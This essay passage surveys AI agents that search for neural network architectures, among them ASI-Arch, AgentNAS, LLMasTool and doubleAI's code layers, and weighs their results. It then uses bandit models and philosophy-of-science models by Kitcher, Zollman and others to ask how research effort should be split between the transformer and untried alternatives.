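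Xu and colleagues describe this as nearly three times Mamba-2's gain over DeltaNet, which is correct but makes a gain of one percentage point sound large. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet, although its designers added the gate to improve on DeltaNet. Most of that deficit came from a single test of yes-or-no questions, so a difference of about one point can depend heavily on one benchmark. The five new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory, so a comparison at equal training time would be less favourable to them.

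An earlier version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* and compared the designs to Move 37, a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo. One commentary, *ASI-ARCH*, called the tone "pure hype" but said the system would let a small team work through a great many ideas. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) later presented the search as one use of a more general system that also works on training data and training algorithms.

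The group's own analysis also makes the comparison with Move 37 hard to defend. In it, a language model sorted the ideas in every design by source.

| Source of the ideas | All designs | The 105 best |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | 51.7% | 48.6% |
| Results of earlier experiments | 38.2% | 44.8% |
| Original | 10.1% | 6.6% |

Original ideas were rarer in the best designs than in the rest, though the percentages are only as reliable as that model's judgement. The best designs mostly used gates and convolutions, often to choose between several parallel paths. Learning from its own experiments may have helped ASI-Arch most. Human researchers also do this, but over fewer experiments than the 1,773 that ASI-Arch ran in a row.

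Meta's agents show a similar pattern. They beat the baseline when they combined existing layers and came close when they had to write new ones, although the two tasks had different baselines. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents arranged known transformer and Mamba layers into 14 designs that beat Llama 3.2's architecture at about a billion weights, the best of them by 3.8% in accuracy. When 20 agents had to write new attention mechanisms, they came within 2.3% and 2.6% of the best human designs on two tests of long texts.

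### A team with different backgrounds

Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, tried to make the agents' ideas more varied. They ran 16 agents on GPT-6 Astra and gave each a different scientific background, such as Bayesian filtering, dynamical systems or streaming algorithms. Each agent kept private notes and could read a shared record of every experiment. Together, the agents had 80 attempts to improve Gated DeltaNet-2, a version of Gated DeltaNet with separate controls for erasing and writing.

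The system decided who would go next with a standard rule for balancing exploration and exploitation. Leaving out a discount for older results, researcher $i$ gets the score

$$A_i=\bar r_i+\kappa\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N_i}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the researcher's average improvement per past attempt, $N_i$ is the number of those attempts, $N$ is the team's total and $\kappa$ sets how much to explore. After 80 team attempts, a researcher who has made two gets a bonus of $1.48\kappa$, and one who has made ten gets $0.66\kappa$. A researcher with few attempts therefore gets another turn even if those attempts failed.

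The best result was Context-First DeltaNet. Besides the usual table $S$, it remembers a single list of numbers $c$ that contributes equally to every query. In simplified form, it predicts the value for a key $k$ as

$$\hat v=c+Sk$$

When the prediction is wrong, the layer first corrects $c$ and then fits $S$ to the remaining error. For example, if the prediction is 5, the right value is 9, and $c$ corrects half of the error, $S$ has to correct only 2 instead of 4. The table can then mainly store what is specific to each key.

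An earlier version of the team's design corrected the table first, which improved text prediction but weakened reasoning and retrieval. A researcher with a background in predictive representations asked why it had failed and reversed the order, which led to this design. A simple loop that keeps only improvements might have discarded the earlier version. This is a small example of how an agent with a record of its failures might escape a local optimum.

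At 1.3 billion weights, with equal training compute, Context-First DeltaNet beat Gated DeltaNet-2 in every category. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 15.74, compared with 16.05 for Gated DeltaNet-2, and its accuracy on common-sense questions was 54.5%, compared with 52.7%. However, its advantage in finding facts hidden in a long text shrank from four points at 150 million weights to 0.4 points at 1.3 billion.

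Without the different backgrounds, the team found its best design at attempt 22 of 80. The full team found its best at attempt 68, and that design's overall improvement was about twice as large. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that varied backgrounds help agents escape local optima, but they ran each version of the team only once, so luck may explain part of the difference. The agents could change only the recurrent layer, and each design had to train at less than 1.2 times the baseline's time per step. This limit saves compute but excludes designs that run inefficiently on current chips.

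### Why agents' proposals resemble one another

Liu's group had to add variety because sixteen copies of one model tend to propose similar ideas. Yoshimura and colleagues, at Sony, say that language models' proposals often follow a narrow set of patterns from their training data. Their system, LLMasTool, therefore uses an algorithm for the broad decisions and leaves only the details to the model. The system extracts modules from existing source code and represents a network as a tree, in which a branch might be a block of layers and a leaf the width of one layer. The algorithm chooses the kind of edit, such as swapping or inserting a module, and usually where to make it. It also decides whether to prompt the model to follow its knowledge, go against it or use it as little as possible.

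The algorithm learns from success without settling on one kind of edit too soon. If an edit has helped $a$ times and failed $b$ times, the program draws a random guess at its success rate from a distribution with the average

$$\frac{a+1}{a+b+2}$$

and picks the edit with the highest guess. An edit that helped once in ten tries averages 17%, while an untried one averages 50%, so the program soon tries the new one. LLMasTool beat earlier search methods by 0.69 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.83 on the harder CIFAR-100. Yoshimura and colleagues also report that relying less on the language model led to better designs.

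Loo and Braga-Neto (2026), in *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, simulated 16 laboratories that designed neural operators. A neural operator is a network that learns to solve a differential equation, for example by predicting a fluid's later state from its present one. The laboratories proposed designs, reviewed one another's results and gained influence through something like citations. Designs could use five known kinds of block. In 99.8% of 4,817 decisions, the model running a laboratory chose to mix blocks from different families, and it never chose to refine its existing design.

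This is partly because the model was following instructions to preserve variety when the laboratories became too similar. When Loo and Braga-Neto replaced the language models with simple rules, the laboratories often settled on a single family of blocks, but their designs were about as accurate as the language models' designs on all five problems. Compared with the rule-based designs, the language models' mixtures had 2.5 times fewer weights on one fluid problem but more weights on three of the other four. The language model was fairly small, with 12 billion weights, and a stronger one might have made better use of its freedom.

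A rule that demands novelty is only as good as its measure of novelty. Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, repeatedly retrained a language model on the image networks it had designed. They accepted a network only if its code differed enough from earlier code, and collected 455 new ones over 22 rounds. They measured similarity as the share of code fragments that two programs have in common:

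$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

and rejected anything above about 0.9. Two programs with 100 fragments each, 90 of them shared, score 90/110 = 0.82 and count as different. Such a filter removes copies but cannot tell a new idea from a new arrangement of an old one. Khalid and colleagues do not claim that the networks beat human designs.

Another approach uses language models and evolutionary search for what each does well. In AgentNAS, by Jeong and colleagues, a language model first designs a complete network for a task. It then chooses up to 20 replaceable parts and writes up to eight versions of each, which gives as many as $8^{20}\approx10^{18}$ combinations. An ordinary evolutionary search tests at most 160 of them. The language model therefore designs both the starting network and the search space, which people had to design in earlier searches.

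AgentNAS had the best result on 11 of 17 varied tasks, including some for which experts had designed competing methods. The language model's first design already beat the best published result on 10. On seven of the tasks the model received no description of the data, and it correctly identified the subject only once, when it recognised chess positions. The model improved its designs quickly and then stalled, after which the evolutionary search usually found further gains. This fits what happened at Amazon, where a language model was also good at finding a decent design quickly but another method had to take over when it stalled. Each main result comes from one run, and the networks were small enough for a GPU with 11 gigabytes of memory.

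### Adding programs to a network while it trains

All these systems choose a design and then train it. The agent of doubleAI, which the company described in a blog post in November 2026, changes the network during training. It works roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads the network's internal activity and looks for what the network is failing to learn. On a small language model, it invented a tool for this that the company calls the phantom gradient, a measure of where the network needs help.
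2. It writes several small programs and ranks them by how well they would meet that need.
3. It inserts the best one as a new layer, which the company calls a code layer.
4. Training continues, and gradient descent learns how much the network should rely on the new layer.

A simple equation shows how a program and gradient descent can work together. Let $h$ be the numbers passing through the network and $P$ the program. The new layer could output

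$$h'=h+g\,P(h),\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial g}=\nabla_{h'}F\cdot P(h)$$

where $F$ is the loss and $g$ is a single learned number. If $g$ starts at zero, the network's output does not change at first. The second formula then tells the agent whether using a little of the program would lower the loss. It works even if the program contains sorting or yes-or-no decisions, which have no useful slope of their own. The agent can therefore make a large change to the design without first making the network worse, which is precisely what someone stuck at a local optimum needs.

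Code layers produced the jump from 33% to 79% at in-between sizes on CLRS-Text. doubleAI also compared layers that the agent added during training with the same layers present from the start, and reports that the timing mattered. If that holds up, an ordinary search could test the right final design and still reject it, because it trains every candidate from a fixed plan. Some of the layers look unlike anything a person would normally write. One computes gradients of the network's internal activity within a single forward pass and uses them to correct that activity.

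In another experiment, the company used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent to modify its own architecture. The model gained a layer that reads its internal activity, and its accuracy on the 2026 AIME and HMMT mathematics contests rose from 64% to 71%, a gain of about four problems out of only about 60.

The CLRS-Text result is large, but the benchmark is unusually favourable to this method. Its tasks are textbook algorithms, which any good coding model already knows, so the agent may have built into the network some of what the network was supposed to learn. A harder test would use a task with no known algorithm. As of early December 2026, no outside group is known to have repeated either result.

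### The dispute over new paradigms

Most of this evidence supports the view that agents trained on past research will mainly recombine it. ASI-Arch's best designs contained few original ideas, the simulated laboratories almost always mixed known blocks, and Amazon's agents needed a push to change direction.

Sankaralingam (2026), who works at Nvidia, argues in *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* that human designers search too narrowly. His paper is about chip design, not neural networks. Even a simplified processor with 20 yes-or-no choices and 30 settings of ten values each has about $10^{36}$ possible designs ($2^{20}\times10^{30}$), and he estimates that a company seriously considers only 50 to 100 fundamentally different ones per generation. Engineers try thousands of cache sizes but rarely reconsider the overall design.

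Sankaralingam's main example is running language models, which mostly takes arithmetic when reading a prompt and fast memory when generating the answer. Hardware that handles the two phases differently could process 1.8 to 2.5 times as much, and simple calculations would have shown this years earlier, but chip companies kept building uniform chips. He blames incentives, saying that academics lacked the usage data and were rewarded for clever mechanisms, while companies avoided risk. Jones blames similar pressures for the narrow search in AI. AI agents don't face these career incentives, and they can propose hundreds of designs a day.

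To test whether agents can invent, Sankaralingam gave them problems from published papers with the solutions removed. Across 165 runs, 32% produced the published solution and 64% produced a different one that he judged valid. These results are not conclusive, because a model may have read some of those papers during training and remembered the answer. The agents also received a clear statement of the problem, which Sankaralingam considers the scarce part of invention. In his own example, most of the discovery was noticing that the two phases need different hardware.

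Recombining known parts can produce a new paradigm, as it did with the transformer, which was largely a combination of existing parts with recurrence left out. So the low share of original ideas in ASI-Arch's designs does not show that agents could never find a comparable architecture. A fairer test would be to train a language model only on text from before 2017, give it the problem of translation and see whether it proposes removing recurrence. This would be expensive, but it would separate invention from memory better than any experiment so far.

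In a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, Sankaralingam describes the change as one from scarce ideas to scarce evaluation. This is even more true of neural networks, because agents do not reduce the compute needed for a large training run. ASI-Arch chose its designs at 20 million weights and Liu's team at 150 million. If a better architecture loses at those sizes, as in the example of the crossing curves, agents will reject it just as people would. Agents therefore only half fulfill Tworek's hope that they will make new designs inexpensive to try.

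Agents still waste many of their attempts. Chandran and colleagues count about 65% of the experiments on Amazon's book-grouping system as productive. The rest were failed runs, repeated tests and tiny changes. In a separate 120-attempt test of ASI-Arch, Xu and colleagues found that 37.4% of attempts produced a design that met the requirements.

No leading model is publicly known to use an agent-designed architecture. The largest agent-found designs described here have 1.3 billion weights, about a two-thousandth of Kimi K3's total. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their full designs secret, so one of their models could already use an agent's idea without outsiders knowing.

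## How much research effort should go to untried methods?

AI agents can now propose far more designs than anyone can afford to train at full size. Laboratories have to choose between using their compute on the transformer, which they know works, and on untried methods that will probably fail. Statisticians and economists have studied this kind of choice for decades, and philosophers of science have asked how a whole research community should make it.

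### A bandit with two arms

The usual model is the two-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses between two slot machines. In the simplest version, the gambler knows what one machine pays on average but can learn about the other only by playing it. Playing the unknown machine may lose money, but it provides information, which is worth more the longer the gambler plans to keep playing.

Suppose the incumbent yields 1 unit of output per period. A challenger has a 5% chance of yielding 3 and is otherwise worthless, and a decisive test costs 2 periods of output. If the challenger is good, switching to it gains 2 units per period, so with $T$ periods left the test pays if

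$$0.05\times2\times T>2,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad T>20$$

A laboratory that plans 10 periods ahead should refuse the test and one that plans 30 ahead should run it, even if they hold the same beliefs about the challenger. Discounting the future has a similar effect to shortening the horizon. If the gain lasts forever but the laboratory discounts the future at a rate $r$ per period, the gain is worth $2/r$, and the laboratory should run the test only if $r$ is below 5%. An investor who wants a return of 10% per period would turn it down.

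Real tests are rarely decisive, since a good architecture can lose at a small size or with settings developed for the transformer. If a test costs the same but misses half of the good challengers, the condition becomes

$$0.05\times0.5\times2\times T>2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad T>40$$

One failed test also lowers the chance that the challenger is good from 5% to about 2.6%, which makes another test of the same kind worthwhile only if more than 78 periods remain. A laboratory can therefore reasonably drop a challenger after one failure, even though half of all good challengers fail their first test.

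Unreliable tests can still be worthwhile if they are cheap. Suppose a small experiment costs 0.2 periods of output, misses half of the good challengers and rejects 80% of the bad ones. The laboratory then runs the decisive test only on those that pass. The average cost per challenger is

$$0.2+2\times(0.05\times0.5+0.95\times0.2)=0.63$$

and the procedure pays after about 13 periods instead of 20. For the same money, it finds about 1.6 times as many good designs as testing every challenger fully. The danger is that small experiments may always miss the same kind of design, such as one that overtakes the transformer only at large sizes. Testing more challengers in the same way would never find it.

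Nobody knows the actual numbers for the transformer, and some of them keep changing. For example, if the incumbent improves from 1 to 2 while the laboratory runs its test, a good challenger gains only 1 unit per period, and even the decisive test needs 40 periods to break even.

### Ten laboratories and no test

Now suppose there are ten laboratories with 15 periods left, and each can copy a success immediately. No laboratory will run the decisive test for its own benefit, because its expected gain is 0.05 × 2 × 15 = 1.5 and it would have to give up 2. The field therefore misses a test with an expected gain of 15 for all ten laboratories together, more than seven times what one laboratory would give up to run it.

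With 25 periods left, the test would be worthwhile even for one laboratory, which would gain 2.5 for a cost of 2. But it would do better still if another laboratory ran the test. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes exploration as a type of public good for this reason, and notes that individuals acting alone may explore too little. Secrecy lets the inventor of a successful design keep more of the gain, but if laboratories also hide their failures, others will repeat them.

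*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2020) reviews economic models that lead to similar conclusions. In one by Daron Acemoglu, researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when society would benefit from keeping an alternative alive. In another, by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, each discovery makes further ones possible, and firms race to pursue research with the earliest returns rather than research with larger benefits later. This resembles Jones's complaint that pressure for quick results has narrowed AI research.

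### Kitcher's chemists

Even researchers who care only about finding the truth can divide their work badly. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or guess and build toy models. Each chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays and nobody builds a model. The example is based on DNA, whose structure James Watson and Francis Crick found with the help of models.

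In one version, Kitcher supposes that method $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i(1-e^{-kn})$ when $n$ people work on it. Here $p_i$ is the method's promise, the best chance it could ever have, and $k$ measures how quickly additional people help. If only one of the two methods can work and there are $N$ people in total, the best number to put on the first method is

$$n=\frac{kN+\ln p_1-\ln p_2}{2k}$$

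With 100 researchers, $k=0.05$, and promises of 60% for the incumbent and 10% for the challenger, the formula puts 68 people on the incumbent and 32 on the challenger. This gives a 66.0% chance that one of the methods succeeds, compared with 59.6% if everyone works on the incumbent. The challenger should get about a third of the researchers, even though it is only one-sixth as promising, because those 32 people would add only about two percentage points to the incumbent's chance of success.

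If progress rises more slowly as people are added, with $k=0.01$, all 100 should work on the incumbent. The case for exploration therefore depends on whether the incumbent already has nearly all the people it can use. Transformer research may not have reached that point, since more people and compute still bring steady improvements.

Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass. For these, the share of a method's promise that a group achieves is

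$$3x^2-2x^3$$

where $x$ is the number of people on it divided by the number it needs. If a new architecture needs 40 people, a group of five achieves only about 4% of its promise, and a group of 20 achieves half. Eight groups of five, each with its own unusual architecture, would then learn much less than one group of 40. A field can therefore have plenty of explorers and still explore badly, which is a serious possibility for designs that need new chips and software as well as a new model.

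Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous calculations showing that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on the idea anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it. That is easier to accept in hindsight because the continents do move, but he says the same of Joseph Priestley, who wrongly went on defending the phlogiston theory of burning after nearly all chemists had given it up.

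Nobody assigns scientists to methods, but Kitcher and, later, Michael Strevens argued that self-interest could distribute them. If scientists earn credit in proportion to what they add to a project's chances, some will leave a crowded project for a neglected one. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) point out that this works only if scientists know what the others are doing. They simulated 500 scientists at random points on a square surface, 35 units wide, whose opposite edges join. The scientists chose between two equally promising projects, the second of which needed more people.

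When scientists could see everyone else's choice, most worked on the harder project, as they should have. When they could see only colleagues within 12 units, or about 37% of the surface, most chose the easier one. When they could see less than 7 units away, or about an eighth of the surface, nobody worked on the harder project. A scientist who sees few colleagues does not realise how crowded the easier project is. AI researchers have this problem too, because the leading companies do not publish most of their work on architecture. Those companies could also be exploring alternatives in secret, in which case outsiders would overestimate how neglected the alternatives are.

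### When a community settles too early

In 1991 the organisation theorist James March showed another way sensible learning can reduce exploration. He simulated an organisation with an official view of the world. The organisation revises this view to match members whose beliefs are more accurate, while members gradually adopt the official view. If they adopt it quickly, they lose their mistakes, but they also lose correct minority beliefs before the organisation has learned from them. Organisations with slower-learning members ended up knowing more. The model doesn't include experiments, so it explains how an organisation can lose a good idea but not how it would find a new one.

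Kevin Zollman's models of 2007 and 2010 put a group of scientists in front of the two-armed bandit. In the first, one method works 50% of the time, and everyone knows this. The other actually works 50.1% of the time, but for all the scientists know it could be 49.9%. In each round:

1. Every scientist uses the method that she currently thinks is better 1,000 times.
2. She sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
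3. She updates her belief by the rules of probability.

In 1,000 trials, the better method has about a 46% chance of succeeding fewer than 500 times, which counts as evidence against it. If everyone sees the same unlucky results, they may all abandon it at once. Nobody then produces new evidence about it, so the group cannot discover its mistake. When the scientists stand in a ring and see only their two neighbours' results, the effect of unlucky results spreads more slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep trying the better method. Zollman found that these poorly connected groups took longer to agree but were right more often. Stubborn scientists had a similar effect, but stubbornness combined with poor connections could keep a group from ever agreeing.

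Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the early 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005. A well-known paper reporting that an early transformer had failed with SGD could have discouraged others in the same way.

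*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with other numbers and found that the advantage of having fewer connections usually disappears. With ten scientists, it shrank to less than two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and to nothing at 52.5%. Larger groups also benefited less. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, the fully connected group chose correctly in 99.12% of runs, after 20 rounds on average. The ring was always right but took 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

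Some temporary diversity was still needed in all the models Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. The main idea that failed was creating it by restricting communication. They would rather have scientists keep investigating both options, or have a field require more evidence before it drops one. Zollman agrees that diversity matters mainly when a problem is difficult. He also cites several experiments in which groups of people searching for good solutions sometimes did better when they shared less information.

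Research on architectures seems to belong in both categories. Thousands of people can run small experiments, so the field should quickly notice a design that is much better at small sizes. But only a few laboratories can run full-size tests, they run few of them, and designs often differ by only a percent or two. A field is most likely to drop a good method after one bad result under these conditions. The remedy is for some laboratories to keep testing a promising new design after its first failure, which doesn't require anyone to hide results.

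Copying whatever looks best can also hold a field back. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) found this in 2,301 simulations of scientific communities. Each scientist was a small neural network that gathered data about an artificial world and sometimes copied parts of another scientist's network. The scientists could judge theories only on data they had collected, but Louis and Dubova measured each theory's error against the whole world. A strong preference for copying apparently successful theories reduced the median error of the worst quarter of theories from 168 to 114. It raised the median error of the best quarter from 68 to 88, even in communities that were good at telling good theories from bad. Copying had removed the variety from which better theories might have come.

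AI laboratories can test a model on new data, so they are less likely than these simulated scientists to mistake memorisation for success. But they face a similar problem when they use a design's performance at a small size to judge how it will perform at a large one. It might help if researchers did not always copy the best-performing design. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members picked at random among the options better than their own could outperform groups whose members always picked the best one.

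In all these models the best option stays the same, but a new kind of chip could change which architecture is best. *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* (2023) analyses a network of people who face changing conditions. If all their links are strong, they all move to whatever is currently best and stop experimenting. In the long run, they do about as well as people who choose at random.

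### How narrow AI research has become

To measure whether AI research was narrowing, Klinger and colleagues used an algorithm to sort AI papers from a large public archive into more than 500 topics. The archive held 1.84 million papers from all fields, the latest from August 2020. One of their measures of diversity depends on how evenly research is spread over topics and on how different the topics are:

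$$D=\sum_{i\neq j}d_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of research on topic $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two topics, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. If two topics each have half of the research, $D$ is 0.5 when their distance is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0.2.

By this measure, and by another based only on how evenly research was spread across topics, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. A third measure, which ignores how much research each topic gets, levelled off earlier. Papers involving companies were less diverse than the rest on every measure, even in samples of equal size. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and computing infrastructure, and did relatively little work on symbolic methods or evolutionary algorithms. After adjusting for size and type of institution, the researchers found that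 MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the least diverse institutions, along with Google and Microsoft, although these individual estimates are uncertain.

The results fit Jones's account only loosely. They show that diversity stopped growing during a boom, which is a weaker finding than the narrowing in the paper's title. They also measure diversity of subject matter rather than method. If every researcher in medicine, robotics and law used a transformer, the field could still look diverse. Raschka's count of open language models is better evidence about architectures, but it covers finished models and provides little information about failed experiments.

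The money going to alternatives is also hard to add up. Core Automation and AMI Labs have together raised about $1.1 billion, but AMI Labs raised most of that and may spend little of it on new architectures, because LeCun mainly wants to change the training objective.

AsiaOne's *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a company that has moved further from the transformer. Accelerated Understanding, founded by Anima Anandkumar and Benedikt Jenik, builds neural operators for physics and introduced its first model in August 2026. The company says the model handled five trillion pieces of data in one prompt, about five million times what leading language models usually accept. A number in a physics simulation is not comparable to a word in a document, so the figure is not evidence that the design would work for language. The company wants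 to sell one model for chip design, robotics, weather and geology, where it competes less directly with chatbots. Anandkumar would not discuss its funding.

According to documents that Reuters saw, investors had offered the founders a 35% stake in Project Prometheus, a company backed by Jeff Bezos, and outlined more than $2 billion in capital. The founders kept their own company instead. Prometheus raised $12 billion in June 2026 to automate the manufacture of complex physical systems. That is more than ten times the known funding of Core Automation and AMI Labs combined, but Reuters does not report which architecture Prometheus uses.

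So well-known researchers can raise large sums for unusual approaches. It is unclear whether less famous people can, which matters because the transformer's inventors were not famous when they began. Nobody publishes how the largest laboratories divide their compute between the transformer and alternatives, though that would be the most useful number for this question.

### The case for improving the transformer

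Work on the transformer brings large, fairly certain gains quickly. Most alternatives fail, including most of the small modifications that Narang's and Zhao's groups tested. With a 1% chance of success instead of 5%, the decisive test in the first example is worth running only if more than 100 periods remain.

A common design also has benefits. Fishman and Hancox-Li point out that vision researchers can now read papers about language more easily, and a technique from one area often works in another. Every group that adopts a different architecture gives up some of these benefits. Fishman and Hancox-Li still want alternatives to survive, partly because scientists who use machine learning can trust a result more if several different methods agree on it.

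A few explorers may also be enough, because everyone can copy a success. The transformer had eight inventors, and most of the field adopted their design within a few years. Suppose a better design exists and each exploring group independently has a 2% chance of finding it in a given year. The chance that at least one of $n$ groups succeeds is

$$1-0.98^n$$

or 64% with 50 groups, 87% with 100 and 98% with 200. The second hundred groups add only 11 percentage points. If the groups try similar things, they add even less, so it matters more how varied the explorers are than how many there are.

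This argument works best for designs that run on existing tools. Other laboratories could copy a new recurrent layer in weeks, but they would need years to copy a design that depends on its own chip. The argument also depends on explorers being able to recognise a success. The eight people who developed the transformer could do that in 2017, when training its base version took about twelve hours on eight graphics processors. Today a new design has to compete with models that cost far more to train.

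For designs that run on ordinary chips, the best use of additional money may therefore be larger and fairer tests of existing ideas. At 1.2 billion weights, a run took Zhao's group about 128 chip-hours. Testing 100 alternative designs at that size, with 25 configurations each, would take 320,000 chip-hours, or about two weeks on 1,000 chips. That would be expensive for a university, but a leading laboratory could easily afford it. The laboratory should also train a few of the losing designs at larger sizes, in case one of them catches up.
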